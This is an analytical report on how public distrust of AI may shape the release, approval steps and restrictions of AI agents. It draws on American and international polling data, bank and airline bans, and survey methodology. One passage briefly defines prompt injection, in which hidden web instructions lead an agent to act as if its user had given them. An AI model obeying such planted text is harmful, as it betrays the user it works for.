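# Public distrust of AI and its effect on the pace and form of agent deployment

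## What distrust and deployment mean, and how one could affect the other

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as buying, booking, sending or driving, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. Agents include shopping assistants like Meta's Muse, programs that write and send email, and robotaxis (driverless taxis). Companies have released agents to the public at a growing rate since late 2024. Meanwhile, Americans have become warier of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

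Releases have gone ahead despite distrust, but distrust may still have had an effect. Without it, the same products might have been released sooner, reached more countries or required fewer confirmations from users.

### From advice to action

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates and takes actions in an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 products, required each system to be able to use outside software at least three times on its own and to have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things as well as read them. The index also notes that an agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot's bad output usually does damage when a person acts on it.

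Suppose a woman in Atlanta wants to fly to London. At the level of *advice*, the system finds and compares flights, and she buys the ticket. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, works this way when it tracks flight prices for a user. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) announced this feature.

At the level of *action after approval*, the system makes the purchase once she agrees. In Muse, as described by the travel-industry publication PhocusWire, she asks for a trip, and Duffel, a British company with access to live airline systems, supplies the options. She confirms one and approves a single payment. The payment service Stripe Link then gives the airline a single-use virtual card number. An *approval step* is the point at which the agent must stop and get her consent. Some approval steps are technically enforced. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*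 (2026) covered a November 2026 trial by Mastercard and three partners in which the traveller approved a specific booking and amount, and the system would have blocked any payment that did not match. The agent never saw the card number, and any further purchase would have needed fresh approval.

At the level of *action without approval*, she gives dates and a maximum price, and the agent buys a ticket without checking with her. Products already differed on this point at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval at checkout, whereas Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, proceeded on its own once instructed.

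*Delegation* means handing a task to an agent, whether or not the person keeps the final decision. An *agent-placed order* is a purchase that the agent itself completes, not one that a person makes after AI advice. Some cases are borderline. According to Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, OpenAI had users of its agent take over at sensitive steps such as payment, so the agent did nearly all the work of booking, but the human still bought the ticket.

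Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities. A very capable agent might still have to consult its user before each action. If this is right, an approval step does not by itself show that an agent is weak, and public opinion could be one influence on how much autonomy developers allow.

### Pace and form

Distrust could affect both the pace and the form of deployment. *Pace* is when, where and how fast companies release agents and people adopt them. *Form* is what the released product is allowed to do and under what conditions. It covers the product's approval steps, its spending limits, the tasks it refuses and the countries where it is not available.

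Google's help page, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, lists several such conditions. In spring 2026 the agent was open only to adults in the United States, in English, with a personal account and a subscription to Google's most expensive AI plan. Other limits apply to what an agent can do. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported that OpenAI had trained its agent to refuse bank transfers. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

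Restricting the form of an agent can speed up its release. A company that adds approval steps may be willing to launch earlier than it would have without them, so counting launches alone could miss the whole effect of distrust. Excluding a country at launch is a restriction on the product's form, and it is also a delay if the product arrives there later.

### Four attitudes under one word

Pollsters use "trust" for at least four attitudes:

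- concern about what AI will do to society, as when Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited;
- confidence in the companies that make it;
- belief that a given system is competent ("Is ChatGPT reliable?");
- willingness to rely on it oneself, when it could cause harm.

A person can be high on one of these and low on another. A translator may expect AI to ruin her profession and think poorly of the firms behind it, yet let an agent book her a cheap flight because she has found that it picks better flights than she does. Someone who is excited about AI in general may refuse to give any program his card details. Mario Gavira, chief marketing officer of Travelier, expressed a similar mix of views when PhocusWire asked him about Muse. He called the single-use cards a smart move that created "the right security barriers",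 but thought Meta's privacy record made it very hard to trust the company enough to let its agents act autonomously.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, the psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceived trustworthiness (a judgement about the system), trust (a willingness to rely on it) and trusting behaviour (actually relying on it). They also separate trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons might well be more efficient.

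Here, *trust* means willingness to rely on a system or company when it could cause harm. Where a survey measured concern or confidence instead, this report uses that word, because people can become more concerned about jobs without becoming less willing to let an agent book a flight.

### Four routes from distrust to deployment

Distrust could affect deployment most directly through *user refusal*, in which people decline to use agents, or start and then give up at the approval step. If this happens to any significant extent, people who distrust AI should use agents less than others with the same access, price and need. Use should also fall after a *salient failure*, meaning a widely reported accident or error by an AI system, even for rival products that had no part in it.

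Companies may design a product cautiously or hold it back because they expect unease, before anyone has refused to use it (*company anticipation*). Evidence of this would include approval steps stricter than the law, the card networks or the agent's error rate require; later launches in warier countries with similar laws; and controls that loosen as customers grow comfortable, even if accuracy has not changed. Public statements are weak evidence of anticipation. Google told PhocusWire that it wanted to be "super thoughtful" about letting agents book travel because flights and hotels are large, infrequent purchases, a reason that would hold even if the public trusted AI completely. Anticipation can also hide refusal, because if the approval steps reassure people, usage records will show little resistance even though distrust shaped the product.

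*Third-party conditions* come from the businesses an agent has to deal with, such as banks, retailers, airlines and insurers. In October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Other large American banks have also restricted agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). United Airlines banned booking by AI agents in November.

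A bank's wariness of agents is different from the public's distrust. If customers' distrust lay behind the blocks, we would expect complaints or customer research to come first, firms with warier customers to act earlier, and the rules to be more lenient toward agents that leave the customer in control. United's rule makes no such allowance. Its definition of an agent, quoted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026), applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Covering supervised agents would do little to reassure travellers who fear losing control, so the rule makes more sense as a limit on who can access the booking system.

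CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) gives the airline's reasons for the ban: shared passwords can expose sensitive information, agents may make unintended purchases, and a check-in by an agent could break federal rules on baggage declarations. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt offered CBS News a commercial explanation, that United did not want another powerful intermediary or the cost of a surge in automated flight searches. Insurers could also set conditions on the use of agents, by excluding losses that agents cause or charging more to cover them. One would then have to check whether the insurers were responding to insurance claims or to public opinion.

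The last route is *public rules*, in which officials respond to voters' worries by writing laws or refusing permits. If public opinion is driving these decisions, sponsors should cite their constituents' concerns, legislators from warier districts should be more willing to vote for restrictions, and new rules should follow shifts in opinion even without an accident to prompt them. A rule affects deployment only if it makes companies change an agent, or withhold it, where the rule applies. Otherwise, it is evidence about politics but not about deployment.

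### What else could explain slow or cautious deployment

Each of these observations has other possible explanations. The agents may simply work badly, which is the hardest explanation to separate from distrust because bad performance causes distrust. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system drops quickly when people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Distrust counts as a separate cause only if it has an effect that the errors do not, such as keeping people from using an agent after it has improved.

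Low use of an agent is weak evidence of what people think of it when it comes only with a company's most expensive subscription. The same is true when the agent isn't connected to shops and suppliers, because nobody can delegate a purchase that it can't make. When Muse launched, Duffel's link covered flights but not yet hotels, and Ira Vouk, who founded the AI Hospitality Alliance, told PhocusWire that only Google had solved the problem of connecting to hotel rates and availability. Someone who trusts an agent may also have little to gain from it, for example because she flies only twice a year and enjoys choosing the flight.

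That leaves legal and security risks that would exist even without public distrust. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to this attack in two of the five browser agents in their index. A bank would have to guard against it even if all its customers trusted AI. The same index records that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, which is a dispute between two companies.

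Any of the five factors can operate alongside distrust, so useful comparisons hold them steady while trust varies. Even then, the direction of causation is uncertain. People who use an agent and find that it works may come to trust it. A survey taken afterwards would then show trusting users and distrustful non-users, even though distrust had kept nobody away.

### What a survey can measure

A survey records a *stated attitude*, which is what a person tells a pollster about AI. How well the answers represent a whole population depends mostly on how people entered the sample.

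In a *probability sample*, chance selects the respondents. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by mail from a random draw of residential addresses, so nearly every American adult could be chosen. Random selection lets a statistician estimate the sampling error. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people and an even split, that is 3.1 percentage points either way. Weighting the sample to match the population usually widens the margin somewhat.

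An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed themselves up, often through an advertisement and for a small payment. Some of them answer at random to collect the money. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. It also discusses a 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of young American adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

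Those are rare attitudes among young respondents, which false answers distort most. Across a broader set of questions, Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that the average error of three opt-in samples was about twice that of three probability panels. Pew also acknowledges that opt-in polls can do about as well as traditional ones for some purposes, including election polling.

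The problem may be getting worse. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites work that found signs of AI bots in 6% to nearly 20% of responses on most of the panels it tested, and in 41% on one. He also cites studies in which statistical adjustment did not reliably remove the bias, and repeats a warning from the American pollsters' association that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in poll is misleading. Polls about AI may have a further bias, because people who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than those who never would.

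*Observed behaviour* is what people do, as shown by usage, payment or ride records, and it often differs from what they say. Everett and colleagues describe people who report trusting an AI system but never use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but still let its moral advice change their judgements.

Public distrust of AI and use of agents often don't contradict each other, because the people who distrust AI may not be the people who use agents. If 50% of adults distrust AI and 30% use agents, the two groups need not share a single member. They must overlap only when the shares add up to more than 100%. If 60% distrust AI and 55% use agents, at least 15% do both. Even those people may be consistent. A translator who fears for her profession may let an agent book a cheap flight, because her distrust is about AI's effect on society and the booking is a small risk, with an approval step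 to catch mistakes. Other people use an agent because an employer requires it. To show that people who report distrust don't mean it, a researcher would need survey answers and usage records from the same person, about the same task at the same stakes, where that person was free to refuse.

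## Polls of Americans repeated over time

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. The figures below, all percentages, come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

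| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern has stayed close to 50% since then. The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could easily be due to chance. For simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, and weighting makes it larger.

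Pew used a longer version of the question only in 2021, according to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026). That version first explained that AI programs learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Later surveys asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concern changed by one point between the first two surveys, when the wording changed. The 14-point jump came afterwards, between two surveys with the same wording.

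Overall concern has been level since 2023, but it has changed considerably within age groups. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults used to be the least worried age group and are now among the most worried. The share of them who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Age groups are much smaller than the full sample, and the margin of error for a group of 400 people would be about five points either way, but the rise in concern among young adults is too large to be noise.

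### Other polls, and the effect of a middle answer

Roser compared five 2026 surveys, including Pew's, all of which used probability samples. For Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults online in May and asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives.

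In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI is good or bad for society. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported the totals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked how AI would affect the United States over the next decade. The center's figures below come from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Roser used a later Annenberg survey of 1,320 adults, from June and July.

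| Poll | Negative (%) | Middle answer or no opinion (%) | Positive (%) | Negative, as % of those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center: concerned or excited | 52 | 37 | 9 | 85 |
| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 81 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: effect on the country | 42 | 41 | 17 | 71 |
| Quinnipiac University: harm or good in daily life | 55 | 11 | 34 | 62 |
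| Ipsos: bad or good for society | 57 | 1 | 42 | 58 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by more than five to one in Pew's poll but only about four to three in Ipsos's. Much of that gap probably comes from the different answer options. Gallup and Ipsos asked fairly similar questions, and if the same public had answered both, about 33 of the 52 points in Gallup's middle category would have gone to "good" and 18 to "bad" once people had to choose. This estimate is rough, since the wording differs and the polls were five months apart, but it suggests that people in the middle lean towards AI and that Pew's ratio exaggerates how hostile Americans are. In the Ipsos poll, only 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, though just 2% called it "extremely good".

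Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

The polls agree less well about the trend. In Gallup's polls, the share saying AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise may have come from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Americans have grown more negative since 2021, and probably since 2025, but hardly at all since 2023. The change among young adults is more consistent. Gallup found that the share of them seeing more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

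Questions about the pace of AI give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September thought AI was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

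Pew had asked a similar question in February, but with "not sure" as an option. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63% said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Those who chose "not sure" seem to be mostly people who would otherwise have given a neutral or favourable answer, much like the people in Gallup's middle category.

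Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. About a week later, an Ipsos poll found that "bad for society" led "good for society" by 15 points. The different questions may explain the different results, since someone who finds AI useful can view it favourably and still think it bad for society.

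### Confidence in companies and in government

A traveller who gives an agent access to her payment card relies on the company that runs it, so confidence in companies is more directly relevant to the use of agents than concern about society is. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share who doubted that government could regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

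Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, a much wider group than the companies that build it. In May 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

Small differences in wording also change the results on government. In March 2025 Pew asked whether people trusted "the U.S.", without specifying the government, to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% had at least some trust and 47% had little or none. Because the wording differed, that 47% isn't comparable with the 62% of 2024 or the 67% of 2026, and it doesn't show that confidence briefly recovered.

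### How the parties changed places

Several national averages stayed flat because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the clearest example, from a survey the university's researchers led in July 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, almost unchanged since late 2024. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44%, and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%.

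The Rutgers team used an opt-in panel of 5,154 adults, but Pew's randomly recruited panel shows the same crossing on other questions. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | All adults (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited, 2023 to 2026 | 46 → 56 | 59 → 49 | 52 → 52 |
| Little or no confidence in companies, 2024 to 2026 | 59 → 65 | 60 → 53 | 59 → 59 |
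| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 | 54 → 74 | 70 → 61 | 62 → 67 |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers), 2024 to 2026 | 56 → 44 | 45 → 56 | 46 → 46 |

Experience with AI doesn't explain this pattern well. Democrats and Republicans could use the same chatbots and read about the same errors, so experience should have moved them in roughly the same direction unless they used AI very differently. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while overall confidence stayed flat.

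Politics better explains the growing gap between the parties. President Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. In the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but very differently by 2026, and the Washington Times (2026) noted the change of administration in its coverage. Democrats also seem to doubt the current U.S. government more than governments in general. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States.

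Views on pace may also have become more partisan. In a poll of an opt-in panel in late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Ortutay and Sanders reported that, by early October, heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had argued against one. This could have made Republicans less likely to say that AI was advancing too quickly. But the two polls used different panels and slightly different questions, which may explain part of the wider gap.

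Politics probably doesn't explain all of the rise in concern, because the jump of 2022–23 happened in both parties. Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) put Republicans' concern about 15 points higher in both years, so it must have risen by a similar amount. A shared cause, such as the arrival of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed, seems more likely for that jump.

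Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group, so Republicans have not simply kept warming to AI. Party averages can also shift because people change parties. If some AI enthusiasts became Republicans after 2024 and some sceptics became Democrats, the averages could cross even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly and group them by the party they started with.

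Politics is probably the main cause of the split since 2024, but it did not cause the original rise. Experience may have more influence on what people think AI can do. Gallup found that the share who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who think it gives worse financial advice fell by six. The share who think AI does more harm than good was about the same in both years. If attitudes to AI's competence and to its social effects can change separately, better agents could gain users without improving overall opinion of AI in polls.

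### What people say worries them

Jobs come up in nearly every poll. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier.

People are less gloomy about their own prospects than about society's. Only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar difference. Over 20 years, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, while 31% expected it to affect their own lives negatively and 23% positively. This difference matters for agents because people deciding whether to use one mostly weigh the effect on themselves.

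Many Americans also worry that humans will lose control of AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roser cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Both questions are about powerful systems escaping control altogether, which is a much larger concern than whether a shopping agent asks permission before making a purchase.

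In March, 76% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. That share had barely changed in a year, even though many more people now expected AI to do harm. In the same poll, 42% doubted that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, and 28% said they had shared a video that they later learned was fake.

Suspicion of companies' motives is harder to measure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% said businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. In a YouGov poll covered by TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, people expected high earners and technology giants to gain and low-paid workers to lose out. A Utah science teacher told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want".

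Some of the opposition is to AI data centres. Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed having one in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

Very little of this polling is about agents. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, came close to the subject when he told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A self-driving truck is an agent, but he was worried about losing his job to it, not about its safety. The Rutgers team found that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make an unsupervised final decision on hiring, loans or parole. In those cases an institution uses AI to judge someone,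 which is quite different from a customer asking an agent to buy her groceries.

Data security is probably the worry most relevant to agents. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected wider use of AI to make their personal information less secure. An agent that shops or answers email needs access to accounts and messages, so people with this worry have a direct reason to refuse. Agents may also be missing from the answers because pollsters rarely ask about them. Most of these questions offered a fixed list of answers, so respondents could not choose a worry such as an agent booking the wrong flight unless it was listed.

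### Why the trend cannot establish a cause

In Pew's series, concern reached 52% in August 2023, more than a year before companies began releasing agents to the public at a growing rate, so agents cannot have caused that rise. Since then, many agents have come to market and concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. Because distrust hardly changed, it cannot explain why releases sped up or slowed down from year to year. Pew's trend is consistent with distrust having held releases back by a steady amount and with it having had no effect.

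Gallup's and Quinnipiac's numbers changed between 2025 and 2026, but over the same period models improved, more people used them, communities fought over data centres, and a midterm campaign began. With so few surveys in each series, almost anything that grew that year would appear to correlate with distrust. Products could also have influenced opinion, if people became warier because companies were putting AI into so many of the products they used.

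National averages also don't show who refuses to use AI. Concern has grown fastest among adults under 30, who are also heavy users of chatbots. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users were worried, compared with 50% of all adults. This suggests that worry doesn't keep many people from using AI, unless heavy use itself makes people worry. However, the survey covered AI in general, and a worried person who uses a chatbot every day may still refuse to let an agent spend her money.

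## Surveys that compare countries

Concern about AI in the United States has barely changed since 2023, so American polls cannot show how agent use changes when distrust rises or falls. Trust varies much more between countries. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a five-country survey by a public relations firm, found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. If distrust slows adoption, people in distrustful countries should use AI and agents less than similar people elsewhere.

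### The main surveys

Two large surveys published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center questioned more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). In most of those countries, more people were concerned than excited about AI's spread into daily life (АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*, 2026). Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, but found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

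The Gallup and Pew results probably differ mostly because the surveys ask different questions. Gallup compared positive and negative feelings about AI, whereas Pew asks about AI's growing role in daily life and offers a middle answer.

The two pollsters agree more on which countries worry most. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported high levels of worry in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. Such surveys are more useful for ranking countries than for judging whether the world as a whole likes AI.

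Other surveys come closer to measuring trust, or ask about use as well. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people on behalf of the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), when few people had access to an agent. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) presents the 2025 edition of the annual AI Monitor run by the polling company Ipsos. For *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), the consultancy EY asked 18,152 people about their use of AI, including AI that acts without human intervention.

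| Survey | Date | Countries or markets | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 47 | Willingness to trust AI systems; regular use |
| Pew Research Center | Spring 2025 | 25 | More concerned, more excited or equally both |
| Ipsos | 2025 | 30 | Whether products and services using AI make people excited or nervous |
| Edelman | Oct 2025 | 5 | Trust in AI on a nine-point scale; weekly use at work |
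| EY | Published Mar 2026 | 23 | Use of AI, and of AI that acts alone, in the past six months |
| Lippert (Pew) | Feb–June 2026 | 37 | Concern and excitement; expected effect on jobs |
| Diego-Rosell (Gallup) | Published Sept 2026 | 37 | Positive and negative feelings; use; trust |

KPMG and EY both sell AI advice to companies, so they have a commercial interest in reporting that the public is adopting AI. KPMG helped fund the Melbourne study, although the university's researchers say they carried it out independently.

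### Where people trust AI most

Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. In both groups, more people accepted AI than trusted it, at 84% and 65% respectively. Edelman's percentages show how far individual countries can differ. Edelman counted people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on its scale. The last column covers employees only.

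| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use | Use AI at work at least weekly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 87 | 54 | 10 | 60 |
| Brazil | 67 | 35 | 24 | 61 |
| Germany | 39 | 16 | 42 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 18 | 46 | 37 |
| United States | 32 | 17 | 49 | 37 |

Trust had risen in all five countries since November 2023. The rise was 14 points in Brazil, 9 in China and only 2 in the United States, where it could be due to chance. India also tends to rank near the top. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) described a survey of 40,000 people in which India was the most engaged with AI, followed closely by Ecuador and China.

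Pew's results follow the same pattern, but with more exceptions. In 2026 the share of people who were more concerned than excited was 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and 50% in Canada, but it was also 52% in Brazil. Excitement was more common than concern in Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh, and in two rich countries, Israel and South Korea. Those two were also the only exceptions in Pew's 2025 survey, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*. The medians across countries that year were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited.

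Comparisons with the United States need some care even within Pew's data. Pew surveys Americans separately, and Pew Research Center (2025) left them out of parts of its analysis because the two samples were not directly comparable.

### Income, government and exposure

People in poorer countries tend to trust AI more, but low income alone can't explain this, because poorer people within a country don't trust AI more than richer people do. When Edelman asked whether "people like me" would gain from generative AI or be left behind, the poorest quarter of respondents in each of the five countries were more likely than the richest quarter to expect to be left behind.

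Expectations of economic growth help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. Even among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, only 36% expected to be left behind, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans. People who have seen incomes rise quickly may expect a new technology to help them too. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed to be higher in countries with a better economic outlook. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses.

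South Korea is a major exception. According to АПН, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country. They were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet more of them were excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Expecting economic harm evidently doesn't always make people dislike a technology, perhaps because they also expect it to help them personally.

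According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share reached 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. People who expect their government to catch dangerous products have more reason to rely on AI.

But this explanation leaves a lot out. EY chose its group of the eight markets furthest along with AI partly by how positive people felt, and Singapore was not among them. Trust in AI itself was 31 points higher in Brazil than in Britain, but trust in government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI was only ten points higher, at 38%. Edelman did not ask that question in China, where people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

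Exposure to AI can mean hearing about it or using it, and the two seem to have different effects. More than half of people in Japan, Germany, France and Australia told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey. Low concern in a poorer country may mean that many people have no opinion yet. In Bangladesh, only 10% were more excited than concerned, but they still outnumbered those who were more concerned than excited, so the great majority gave neither answer. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, expected many people to have heard of AI without having used it, and warned that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

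Gillespie and colleagues found that half of respondents in emerging economies had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies. In emerging economies, 74% felt able to use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced ones. Ignorance therefore cannot explain high trust among people who use AI.

### Online samples and habits of answering

Some of the extra trust measured in poorer countries may be due to who answered the surveys. Edelman acknowledges that where fewer people have internet access, its online samples are younger, more urban and better off than the population. EY cautions that its results for India, mainland China, Brazil and Japan describe only internet users. Since young and well-off people tend to trust AI more, such samples could make a country look more trusting than it is.

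Age and internet access do not fully explain the pattern, though. In Brazil, 60% of respondents aged 55 and over trusted AI, compared with 40% of Americans aged 18 to 34. In China, trust was 86% or more in every age group. According to the World Bank figures that Edelman cites, 84% of Brazilians use the internet. If Edelman's respondents represented Brazilian internet users well and every offline Brazilian distrusted AI, trust in Brazil would still be about 56% (0.84 × 67%).

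That calculation may be too generous, because Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region but not for occupation, and its samples seem to have included a great many managers. Across the five countries, 63% of managers used AI weekly, compared with 25% of non-managers and about 47% of all employees. These figures imply that roughly half or more of the employed respondents were managers, far more than in an ordinary workforce. If managers were especially common in the Chinese and Brazilian samples, both trust and use there would look higher than they are.

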